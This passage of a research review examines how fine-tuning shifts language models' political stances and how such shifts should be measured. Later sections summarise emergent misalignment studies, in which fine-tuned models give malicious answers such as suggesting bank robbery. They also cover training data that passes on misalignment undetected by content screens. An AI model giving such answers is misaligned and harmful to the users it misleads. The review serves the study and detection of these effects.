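Much of the training material consisted of public statements by politicians. The researchers assigned each statement to a political position using records of which members of Congress co-sponsor one another's bills. Members who support the same bills receive similar scores between 0 and 1, and the researchers divided the scores into five groups. Kamala Harris, for example, scored 0.07, which placed her in the Progressive-Left group. The statements yielded question-and-answer pairs for each group, ranging from 2,093 for the Center to 6,843 for the Progressive-Left. Exercises based on party manifestos, congressional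 bills and the ranking of statements bring the total to roughly 7,000 or more examples for each position.

Prompting an unaltered model requires no training, so it is useful to compare fine-tuning with prompting. Paschalides and colleagues tested the original models with a prompt that named the ideology, and the fine-tuned models with and without the name in the prompt. Every prompt told the model to hold firm political views, so the tests do not show how a fine-tuned model would answer an ordinary user's neutral question.

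Fine-tuning separated distant positions much better than prompting did. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10, the Progressive-Left and Center versions were 2.44 points apart with prompting alone and 7.38 after fine-tuning. Naming the ideology to a fine-tuned model added little.

But versions fine-tuned towards neighbouring positions differed so little that the gaps could be due to chance. The Right-Wing and Conservative-Right versions were 1.9 points apart on the same axis, and the Progressive-Left and Left-Wing versions were 1.0 point apart.

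In another test, each model ranked political statements by how much it agreed with them. A correlation of 1 means two versions ranked the statements in the same order, and −1 means they ranked them in reverse order. With prompting alone, the rankings from the Progressive-Left and Left-Wing versions of Phi-2 had a correlation of 0.38. After fine-tuning, it was 0.45 according to the paper's main text but 0.32 according to its appendix, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning made the rankings more or less similar.

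In the most realistic test, the researchers asked the models whether they would co-sponsor each of 1,000 actual bills, then compared each version with real members of Congress who held the same position. Across the 15 combinations of model and position, the average distance from the real members' mean fell modestly, from 1.30 standard deviations with prompting to 1.04 with fine-tuning. The number of combinations within one standard deviation stayed at seven. Mistral and Llama 3 moved closer to the real politicians on average, while Phi-2 moved further away.

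These results suggest that making a model broadly left-wing or right-wing is much easier than making it represent a particular faction. They do not show whether more examples would help. The politicians often agree with those next to them on the scale, so the training data for two adjacent positions may have been too similar.

### Tens of thousands of text snippets

The largest sets belong to Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*. He trained GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service to produce three versions with different politics:

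- RightWingGPT used 31,848 snippets of text, with a total of 6.8 million tokens.
- LeftWingGPT used 34,434 snippets and 7.6 million tokens.
- DepolarizingGPT, which Rozado designed to combine views from both sides, used 14,293 longer snippets and 17.1 million tokens.

Rozado trained the two partisan versions on text from magazines and books with the matching political lean, and on answers written by GPT-3.5. He does not report what the training cost. At the GPT-4o price of $25 per million tokens, one pass over RightWingGPT's data would cost $170.

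Rozado gave the models 11 political orientation tests. His charts for four of them show RightWingGPT on the right and LeftWingGPT on the left, with DepolarizingGPT closer to the centre on average. The other seven tests gave similar results. Most of the 24 unaltered chat models in the same study scored left of centre on most of the tests, so the fine-tuning for RightWingGPT had to reverse the usual lean. The same procedure can also make a model more moderate, as it did with DepolarizingGPT.

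Rozado calls the amount of data modest, which is fair compared with pre-training, but it is far more than Chen and colleagues used on the same model. Their 1,000 pairs, with answers of under 100 words, probably came to less than 300,000 tokens, and RightWingGPT's data was more than 20 times as large. Rozado did not report trying smaller sets, so his figures don't show whether less data would also have worked. He may also have had a broader aim, since his material covered a whole political outlook, while Chen and colleagues covered one subject at a time.

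### Models that stop avoiding the question

Many chat models avoid taking sides when a user asks about politics. A test that forces a choice of position hides this habit and any effect fine-tuning has on it. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, measured the habit directly. They trained liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open-weight model. They collected 105 replies from each version to each of 105 political statements, and a separate model labelled each reply as agreement, disagreement or a preference not to answer.

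| Model | Original | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

The percentages are the share of replies that avoided taking a position. GPT-3.5 took a side on fewer than one in ten statements before training and on almost all of them afterwards. This counts as a change of stance rather than a loss of refusals, because a statement about taxes or pensions is not a harmful request. Users may notice this effect more than any other.

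Wachter and colleagues call their work a pilot study and do not give the number of training examples in the main text. The study shows that a very small model can become openly partisan, but not how little data that takes. The whole analysis used about 40 GPU hours on an H100 and an A40. At Runpod's prices, this would cost about $24 to $176, far more than a short training run.

### What the studies imply about a minimum

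The table lists the experiments by number of examples. It includes Graham and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4.1.

| Study | Model | Examples | Hardware | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 100 pairs | Two A100s | Clear shift on two untrained subjects; on a third, only leftward |
| Graham and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 200 pairs | OpenAI's service | Shift to the left or right, including on untrained subjects |
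| Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 1,000 pairs | Two A100s | Answers on the trained subject matched the lean of the training data |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 1,000 pairs | OpenAI's service | Larger rightward shifts than Llama-2-7B |
| Agiza and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | 2,300 to 2,800 preference examples, or 9,000 to 11,000 pairs | One A40 | Shift in the intended direction, shown in charts |
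| Paschalides and colleagues | Phi-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Roughly 7,000 or more per position | One 16 GB T4 | Distant positions clearly separated, neighbouring ones often not |
| Rozado | GPT-3.5 | 31,848 or 34,434 snippets | OpenAI's service | Shift to the right or left on political tests |
| Wachter and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-3.5 | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | Far fewer replies that avoid a position |

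The smallest number in the table is 100, but none of these researchers reported a test with fewer, so 50 pairs or 20 might also have an effect. On the other hand, 100 pairs about gender were too few to produce a right-leaning shift on immigration. There is probably no single threshold, because the number needed depends on where the model starts, which way the training pushes it, how consistent the examples are and whether the test covers the subject of the training data.

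The evidence indicates that a few hundred well-made examples, which one person could write by hand, can be enough for a crude shift in a model's politics. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore not count on a shortage of training data to prevent such a shift.

How the effect grows with the amount of data is less clear. Only Chen and colleagues varied the amount, and they did so in one model trained on one subject. Results from different studies can't be compared directly because they use different measures (a bias score between −1 and 1, a GPT-4 score between 0 and 20, and a position on the Political Compass). The larger datasets also served different purposes, so RightWingGPT's use of 31,848 snippets is not evidence that a broad shift needs that many.

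The choice of models also limits these findings. Apart from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the open-weight ones in the table have at most 8 billion parameters. Graham and colleagues' result suggests that newer models with more extensive post-training can also be shifted. But it comes from a closed model whose size OpenAI has not published, and it does not establish how many examples it would take to shift the much larger open-weight models of 2026.

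Nearly all of this evidence also concerns politics in the United States. Paschalides and colleagues point out that a position on the American progressive left may count as centrist or even right-wing in Europe. A model's original training data probably contains far more argument about American parties than about those of a small country, and fine-tuning draws on what the model learned from that data. Shifting a model along the American left–right axis may therefore take fewer examples than shifting it towards a party that hardly appears in the data.

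## Checking that the model's politics really changed

Fine-tuning can change a model's score on a political test by changing its political answers, or only by changing how it handles the test. Such non-political shifts can appear in all four kinds of test that researchers use: questionnaires, open answers that a second model scores, forced choices that software scores by letter, and simulated votes on bills.

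### Questionnaires

Several of the fine-tuning experiments described above relied on the Political Compass Test. Each statement, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", has four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The economic and social scores are weighted sums of the answers, but the website doesn't publish the weights. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked them out by submitting 372 sets of random answers. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. On average, switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points for each statement that affects it, and the social score by 0.47.

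Random answers average out to zero on both axes, but the economic score from a single random run has a standard deviation of about 2 points. A model that answers at random can therefore score 2 points from the centre on one run, while its average over many runs looks moderate. Since most unaltered chat models score left of centre, fine-tuning that damages a model so that it answers at random can look like a move to the right.

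Small changes in wording also change the scores. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, put the same statements to GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B with ten versions of the opening question. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when they asked how it "perceives" each statement, and −3.2 and −4.4 when they told it to "state" its opinion. That gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass website's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, depending on the wording.

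The answer a model gives when forced to choose is also weak evidence of what it tells users who don't force it. Of the 12 earlier studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 10 pressed models to pick one of the four answers. When Röttger's team tested 10 models without that pressure, four gave no usable answers, and the other six gave usable answers to at most about three-quarters of the statements. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 63 argued both sides.

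*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on the grounds that models lean the same way on different questionnaires, as Rozado found. The wording experiment partly supports this, because GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed on the libertarian left under all ten wordings. The test may be good enough to show a model's general direction but too unstable to measure a change of 2 or 3 points. The problem persists in newer models. Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 300 set-ups each and found that instructions, language and answer format all significantly affected the scores.

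### Open answers, letters and votes

Open-ended answers are closer to ordinary use than multiple-choice answers, and the two can differ. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them when Röttger and colleagues asked for a blog post or an opinion piece. It never switched from disagreeing to agreeing. About two-thirds of its changes on economic statements were towards the right. A tester who gave the original model a questionnaire and the fine-tuned model an essay task could therefore find a rightward shift that the training did not cause.

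Researchers usually have another model score the essays. Röttger and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels against 200 answers that two of them had labelled by hand, and the labels were right at least 99 percent of the time. But 79 percent of those answers disagreed with the statement, so labelling every answer "disagree" would have been right 79 percent of the time. Judging whether a paragraph leans left or right is also harder than judging whether it agrees with a sentence. In the 2024 experiments by Chen, He and colleagues, GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and scored the results, so the same model's standard for what counts as right-wing affected both.

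Forced choices scored by letter avoid this problem. The software offers labelled options and records the letter the model picks, or the probability it gives each letter. Graham and colleagues used a forced choice on GPT-4.1. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) objects that a single-token answer restricts what a model can express and doesn't represent how people use chatbots. A model may also favour the letter A, or whichever option comes first. Reversing the options exposes this habit, because a model answering from political preference would pick the same text in either order. Reversal doesn't expose a habit of agreeing with everything, which can push a model towards the edge of the Political Compass.

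Simulated votes test a model on thousands of real proposals instead of a few dozen statements. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions, then compared their votes with the parties' votes. They used only the part of each motion that proposes action, because the preamble often contains persuasive language. Smaller models sometimes changed their vote when the researchers reworded the instruction, but the overall political pattern held.

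A vote alone doesn't show how close the decision was. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "for" from 49 to 51 percent, the vote flips even though the model has barely changed. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues therefore also recorded the probability the model assigned to each vote.

Naming the party behind a motion can also change the result. When the researchers attributed the same text to different parties, GPT-4o-mini was much less likely in all three countries to support it if the named party was right-wing. Paschalides and colleagues told their models which party each bill's sponsor belonged to, so their simulated votes may measure party loyalty as well as policy views.

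### The asker and the language

Describing the person asking can reverse a model's apparent political lean. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three questionnaires to six leading models and changed only the description of the asker. When the prompt did not describe the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democratic voters than Republican voters on 70 to 77 percent of 500 strongly partisan survey questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14 and 43 percent. Describing the asker as a progressive Democrat had about one-eighth as much effect.

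When a prompt doesn't describe the user, the models may assume the user is left-leaning. Asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that such self-reports may not reflect what drives a model's answers. A test of fine-tuning must describe the user the same way before and after. Repeating the test with several descriptions would also show whether the model's politics changed for all users or only some.

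The language of the question can matter as much. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared four versions of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B: the original, the Ukrainian-oriented Lapa, the Russian-oriented Saiga, and MamayLM, which a Bulgarian institute built for Ukrainian use. They asked each model in English, Ukrainian and Russian about ten disputed claims about Ukraine and Russia's war there. For each claim, the model had to divide 100 percent between the internationally recognised position and the Russian state's narrative.

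When the prompt asked for a structured analysis, Lapa, the Ukrainian-oriented model, scored below the four-model average for the recognised position by 9.5 points in English, 12 in Ukrainian and 18.5 in Russian. Saiga, the Russian-oriented model, scored above it by 5.5, 7 and 9 points. In Russian, Lapa scored 50.5 percent, the original Gemma 70 percent and Saiga 78 percent. The models' labels therefore did not predict their stances, and testing only in English would have understated the difference between Lapa and Saiga.

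The prompt's format had an even larger effect on one question. Asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, the original Gemma assigned that position a probability of 35 percent after a structured analysis and 75 percent in a conversational format. In the structured version, it wrote that the evidence for a distinct nation was significantly stronger, then assigned most of the probability to the opposite view. Because the answer moved 40 points without any training, a single percentage is poor evidence of a model's stance.

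Kamińska and Klynina studied one family of models and ten claims about one conflict, so the pattern may not hold for other languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that official versions of the Political Compass in different languages may not be equivalent, so a difference between a model's scores in two languages may come from the questionnaire's translation, the model or both.

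### Neutral training data

Fine-tuning on material with no political content can move a questionnaire score too. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, trained four open-weight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight datasets. These formed four pairs, each with a neutral and a political set for the same kind of task:

| Task | Neutral data | Political data |
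|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | News articles labelled by political leaning |
| Conversation | General conversations | Voters' conversations with language models |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political questions and answers |
| Summarising | Scientific papers | Political news |

Kamal and colleagues tested each model with ten wordings and compared it with its original version. Four models, four tasks and two axes gave 32 comparisons each for neutral and political data. According to their summary, neutral data moved the score significantly in 26 comparisons and political data in 24, although their detailed results support only 23. Training Mistral 7B on summaries of scientific papers moved its economic score by 4.3 points, compared with 2.4 for political news. They found no significant difference between the effects of political and neutral data, and a second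 questionnaire, 8 Values, gave the same result.

The content of the data still made a difference, as the neutral and political versions of a model often differed significantly. Film reviews left Gemma's economic score almost unchanged, for example, while political news moved it by 1.5 points. Llama 3 showed the reverse pattern in the conversation task, where general conversations moved the score by 2.2 points and political ones by less than 0.1. The political sets were not designed to promote one side, and the news articles came from the left, right and centre. The experiment therefore tested the effect of political subject matter, not of one-sided argument.

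A questionnaire given before and after training is weak evidence on its own, because it shows that training changed the answers but not that the political content was responsible. Training on scientific summaries moved Mistral more than twice as far as the gaps that Paschalides and colleagues found between neighbouring positions on the economic axis. The 2024 experiments by Chen, He and colleagues are more convincing because left-leaning and right-leaning examples moved the same model in opposite directions, whereas a side effect of training itself should push both versions the same way.

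### Checks for a claimed shift

Six checks together make a claimed shift credible:

- The untouched model provides the baseline. The tester gives it the same questions in the same language, format and order, and stores its weights in the same number of bits as those of the fine-tuned version.
- A control run trains another copy on neutral data, with the same number, length and format of examples. The effect of the political content is the difference between the political version and this control. A further run with the opposite politics makes the comparison stronger.
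- Several instruments guard against the faults of any one. Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that resemble the expected use, and claims that go no further than the settings tested. A model meant to write news summaries should therefore write some.
- Human raters score a sample of open answers without knowing which version wrote them. Their agreement with one another shows whether the labels are clear, and their agreement with the scoring model shows whether it can label the rest.
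- Repeated sampling covers many wordings and option orders, at the settings that users will have. Kamińska and Klynina ran each question five times and got identical percentages, because they had set the models always to choose the likeliest next word. Those repeats say nothing about how much the answers would vary in normal use.
- A test of general ability, such as arithmetic or reading comprehension, shows whether training damaged the model. The tester should also report unusable answers. Kamal and colleagues had to discard 187 of 2,880 planned questionnaire runs because some fine-tuned models failed to answer every question.

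### An example with invented scores

Suppose a tester fine-tunes one copy of a model on 500 right-leaning answers about taxation and another on 500 cooking answers of the same length. The tester then gives the original model and both copies an economic questionnaire in 16 wordings, varying the order of the answer options. These numbers are invented.

| Version | Questionnaire (−10 to 10) | Open answers (−1 to 1) | Arithmetic test |
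|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | −5.0 | −0.30 | 78% |
| Trained on taxation | −3.3 | −0.28 | 70% |
| Trained on cooking | −3.5 | −0.31 | 71% |

The taxation version scores 1.7 points further right than the untouched model. If the scores vary between the 16 wordings with a standard deviation of 0.8, each average has a standard error of 0.8 ÷ √16 = 0.2, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.28. The shift is six times that size, so a significance test would confirm it. But the cooking version, trained without any political data, also moved 1.5 points to the right. The taxation content can therefore explain only the remaining 0.2 points, which is less than the standard error of the difference.

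The tester then reverses the answer options. The untouched model almost always keeps its answer, while both trained versions change theirs on about 30 percent of the questions, because they now tend to pick whichever option comes first. When the order varies, those answers average zero. The other 70 percent still reflect the original politics, so the expected score is 0.7 × −5.0 = −3.5, which is exactly the cooking version's score. The open answers, which have no options to pick from, hardly changed. Training made both versions worse at taking the questionnaire, as their lower arithmetic scores also suggest, but barely changed their politics.

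## How training on one subject shifts views on others

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can move its political answers on subjects absent from the fine-tuning data. Graham and colleagues call this ideological generalisation. Chen, He and colleagues had already found it in 2024, using examples that openly favoured one side. Graham and colleagues tested whether it also happens with material that looks harmless by training GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 answers about economics, music, food safety or workplace policy. The answers passed moderation and contained no slurs or conspiracy theories, and only one set was factually wrong.

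### The training answers

The three main sets contain answers to the same 200 economics questions, with one set leaning right, one leaning left and one balanced. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption at low rates, the left-leaning one favours taxing capital and wealth, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness. All three sets use dry academic prose. Graham and colleagues also rewrote each set in a chatbot's friendlier tone, and made an "applied" version from 62 practical questions about business and finance.

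The music sets express the tastes of either a conservative country fan or a progressive listener who prefers pop, indie and hip-hop. The workplace set contains 50 answers written as a human-resources consultant who treats individual complaints as signs of systemic inequality. The food-safety sets include the one described earlier, which gives accurate advice in the tone of a wellness magazine, and the factually wrong one, which gives pseudoscientific advice.

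### Breadth

Breadth is the number of untrained subjects on which the model's views shift. GPT-4.1 scores each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so a negative shift is a move to the right. Graham and colleagues average the shifts across all the questions on a subject, and count the subject if the average differs significantly from zero.

Right-leaning and left-leaning economics answers both produced significant shifts on all ten ideological subjects tested. The table shows five of them.

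| Subject of the test | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics | Balanced economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

The average shift across all ten subjects was 0.20 to the right or 0.19 to the left. Answers about everyday preferences such as holidays and food also shifted, but answers to 46 questions about hobbies and practical skills barely changed. The effect may weaken as questions get further from the trained subject. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, which used liberal and conservative conversations as training data, reports that shifts were smaller on tests less related to politics but still affected a task that measures gender bias.

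Two tests that didn't use a judge showed shifts in the same directions. In 159 forced choices between a left-wing and a right-wing option, the right-trained model picked the left-wing option 23 percent of the time, the balanced model 60 percent and the left-trained model 84 percent. Graham and colleagues also used 1,506 survey questions from the Pew Research Center to measure how much closer each model's answers were to Democrats' than to Republicans'. The original model scored +0.047, the right-trained model +0.008 and the left-trained model +0.072.

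When the same economics answers had a chatbot's tone instead of an academic one, the average shift fell from 0.20 to 0.13 on the right and from 0.19 to 0.16 on the left. The academic tone accounts for part of the effect, particularly on the right.

### Amplification

Amplification is how much further fine-tuning shifts a model's views than a prompt does. To measure it, Graham and colleagues gave the original model a prompt containing five training examples and an instruction to keep the same perspective on every subject. They then subtracted the shift this prompt produced from the shift after fine-tuning.

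On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the effect of fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples in the prompt moved the answers by 0.21, compared with 0.26 after fine-tuning, and left-leaning ones by 0.17, compared with 0.24. On the ten other subjects, left-leaning examples in the prompt moved the answers by about 0.15, three-quarters of the fine-tuning effect. Right-leaning ones moved them by only about 0.01 on average, while fine-tuning moved them by about 0.20. Amplification on these subjects was therefore large on the right and small on the left, perhaps because the original model already leaned left and five examples were too few to counter that.

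Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as a cheap way to predict which direction fine-tuning will push a model. Their results support this only for left-leaning data. On criminal justice, right-leaning examples in the prompt moved the model's answers 0.07 to the left, while fine-tuning on the same data moved them about 0.3 to the right.

### Extreme answers

Some of the trained models expressed views on subjects far outside their training data. When asked for an opinion of Black people, the right-trained economics model attributed the remaining racial disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences. When asked about a controversial researcher, the version of that model with a chatbot's tone attributed most of a racial gap in IQ scores to genes. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-trained model argued that redistributing power usually takes violence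 or a credible threat of it.

To measure how common such answers were, Graham and colleagues wrote 85 questions that probe for hard-right views and 85 that probe for hard-left ones. The judge scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. Many of these questions push the model towards an extreme answer, for instance by stating a bigoted claim as fact, so the researchers ran a separate test with eight open questions. Each open question only names a group or topic and asks what the model thinks of it. The model answered each one 20 times.

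| Training data | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Right-leaning economics, chatbot tone | 0.29 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Left-leaning economics, chatbot tone | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0% |
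| Right-leaning music | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Left-leaning music | 0.28 | 0.40 | 6% |
| Workplace policy | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0% |

The rise from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right questions is weak evidence of a right-wing stance, because training on balanced data produced the same score. Right-leaning training also raised the hard-left score from 0.11 to 0.31. Greater compliance may explain both results. *DataShield* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on harmless data leaves a model's recognition of harm intact but makes it more willing to comply with requests. A more compliant model will more often argue an extreme case when prompted, whatever the politics of its training data. In a later rerun of the hard-right questions, however, the right-trained model scored 0.40 on the same scale, compared with 0.29 for the balanced model and 0.14 for the original.

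The open questions are better evidence, since they don't call for extreme answers and the balanced model gave none. But there are only eight, so the 28 percent rate of extreme answers has a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 48 percent. The rate ranged from 70 percent on the question about Jewish people to zero on the questions about gay marriage and women in leadership. With a chatbot's tone, the overall rate fell to 2 percent.

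Most of the eight questions concern common targets of the hard right, such as immigrants, Jewish people and gay marriage, so the left-trained model's 1 percent does not show that left-leaning data is safer. Elsewhere, the left-trained models gave extreme answers on subjects that none of the open questions covered, such as revolution, billionaires and landlords.

### How far to trust the result

The paper comes from a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and no other group appears to have repeated it in full. GPT-4.1 was both the model tested and the judge, a weakness that the forced-choice and Pew questions avoid. Graham and colleagues trained one GPT-4.1 model on each dataset, so their confidence intervals reflect differences between questions but not between training runs. A second run on the same data might shift the model's views less or more. They also chose the test topics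 by hand and tested no reasoning models.

The models scored within one percentage point of the original's 94.6 percent on arithmetic, except for the pseudoscientific food model, which scored 78.4 percent.

Mixing in other data weakened the shift. When Graham and colleagues added 200 ordinary how-to and programming answers to the 200 economics answers, the left-trained model kept about half of its shift and still shifted significantly on all ten subjects. The right-trained model kept a significant shift on only two, the environment and science.

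The effect was also smaller in Gemma 3 12B, the open-weight model used as a check. Training on right-leaning economics moved its judged score 0.04 to the right, and training on left-leaning economics moved it 0.09 to the left. The balanced set moved it 0.06 to the right, further than the right-leaning set did. The original Gemma scored 0.58, somewhat left of the midpoint, and the balanced version scored 0.52, so the balanced set may have moved it towards neutrality. On forced choices, the models fell in the expected order, with the original picking the left-wing option 39 percent of the time, the balanced version 32 percent and the right-trained version 21 percent.

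Gemma is more relevant to a release decision because anyone can download it and repeat the training. Graham and colleagues trained 16 adapters on one H100 in about 1.3 hours in total. At Runpod's price of $4.39 an hour, this costs less than $6, or about 36 cents per adapter. They did not repeat the extreme-view tests on Gemma, so the evidence for extreme answers comes only from a closed model.

### The persona explanation

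Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would give the training answers, then answers questions on other subjects as that person would. The original training data contains text by many kinds of writers, and someone who favours low taxes on capital often has predictable views on policing and the climate. Fine-tuning on economics can make the desired answers more likely by strengthening everything the model has learned about such writers, which also changes its answers about policing.

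Some models' results fit this account better than a simple shift along a left–right scale. One model was trained on answers to music questions written in the voice of a snobbish classical-music professor. It moved right on personal relationships but left on the environment. The model trained on right-leaning economics accepted claims about race phrased in academic language but resisted conspiracy theories. However, Graham and colleagues acknowledge on their workshop slides that they don't really know the mechanism yet.

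One of their own tests suggests that simpler word associations also contribute. They asked the models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, where economic views give no particular reason to prefer one answer. The original model chose right, clockwise or a similar option 47 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent for the right-trained models and about 41 percent for the left-trained ones.

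*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) provides a counterexample. Terry trained the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B on about 100 statements of a favourite sports team, using teams from either coastal states or the American South. If the model had inferred a typical fan's politics, the coastal version should have become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. Instead, both changed in similar ways, with more support for gun rights and for abortion. Their justifications were often confused or contradictory. Terry suggests that the models may have just learned to state opinions, or become less coherent. A favourite team is also a much weaker clue to someone's politics than 200 answers about taxation, so the result limits the persona explanation without refuting it.

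### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave harmfully in general, supports the explanation more directly. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The intention implied by the training data seems to matter, because the same code had little effect when the data presented it as educational, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

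Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. Ideological generalisation differs mainly in that it needs no false or harmful answers.

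Wang and colleagues then examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. Out of 2.1 million components, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" because it responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. They conclude that the model learns such characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies them because a bad character makes bad answers more likely.

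*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar components in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single component caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. The web documents that best matched these components contained stories about villains and domination.

The comparable evidence for politics is more limited. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identified neurons that affect a model's stance on many political subjects and others that affect only one. Inhibiting 5 percent of neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other subjects by an average of 20 percent across the experiments. Shared neurons would explain why views move together, but most of the spread remained,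 and the existence of shared neurons does not prove that the model has adopted a persona.

Emergent misalignment varies between experiments and between questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a test by Dickson in which fine-tuning nine open models on insecure code raised their rate of misaligned answers from 0.07 percent to only 0.68 percent. But in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised the rate from zero to 40.7 percent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions will bring misaligned answers afterwards.

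Superficial features of the data, such as answer length, also matter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The safe advice seemed to reverse the misalignment within 40 examples and to protect the model against another round of risky advice. However, the safe answers were much longer, and the protection disappeared once the researchers equalised the lengths. They also found no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is thus distinct from a loss of refusals, because the model gives harmful answers to harmless questions but does not necessarily comply with harmful requests more often.

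### What a data screen can miss

The screens a host can run on customers' training examples check for harmful content, and Graham and colleagues' economics answers contain none. A single answer in favour of consumption taxes is ordinary economics. The slant shows only across 200 answers, and a reader who noticed it would still have to guess that training on them would affect the model's answers about race or policing.

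Screening training data also fails to catch simpler preferences. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes harmless-looking datasets that shift a model's preferences. Training on one of them raised the model's preference for pandas from 13.4 to 30.0 percent, and a method that estimates the effect before training predicted 25.8 percent. Neither a keyword screen nor a screen for meaning could tell the biased datasets from normal data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote the training data, which consisted of number sequences. The researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still cause misalignment.

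Testing the trained model is therefore more informative than reading its training data, if the tests cover subjects outside that data. Looking inside the model may give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona component became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while their ordinary test still showed no misalignment. A host could run such checks before letting a customer use the altered model, but nobody can require them of someone who trains an open-weight model on a private computer.

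### Shifts that nobody intended

An honest user can cause the same drift without meaning to. The workplace set moved GPT-4.1 left about 90 percent as far as the left-leaning economics set did, with a quarter as many examples. A company that trained a staff helpdesk model on such answers might never ask it about criminal justice, and so never notice the shift. The applied finance sets, which cover topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts, moved the model 0.13 to the right or 0.15 to the left.

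Graham and colleagues wrote these sets with a slant, so the results do not mean that all business data is risky. The balanced version of the applied finance set moved the model by less than 0.01 on average. The main danger is a consistent house style or viewpoint that the examples' writers no longer notice.

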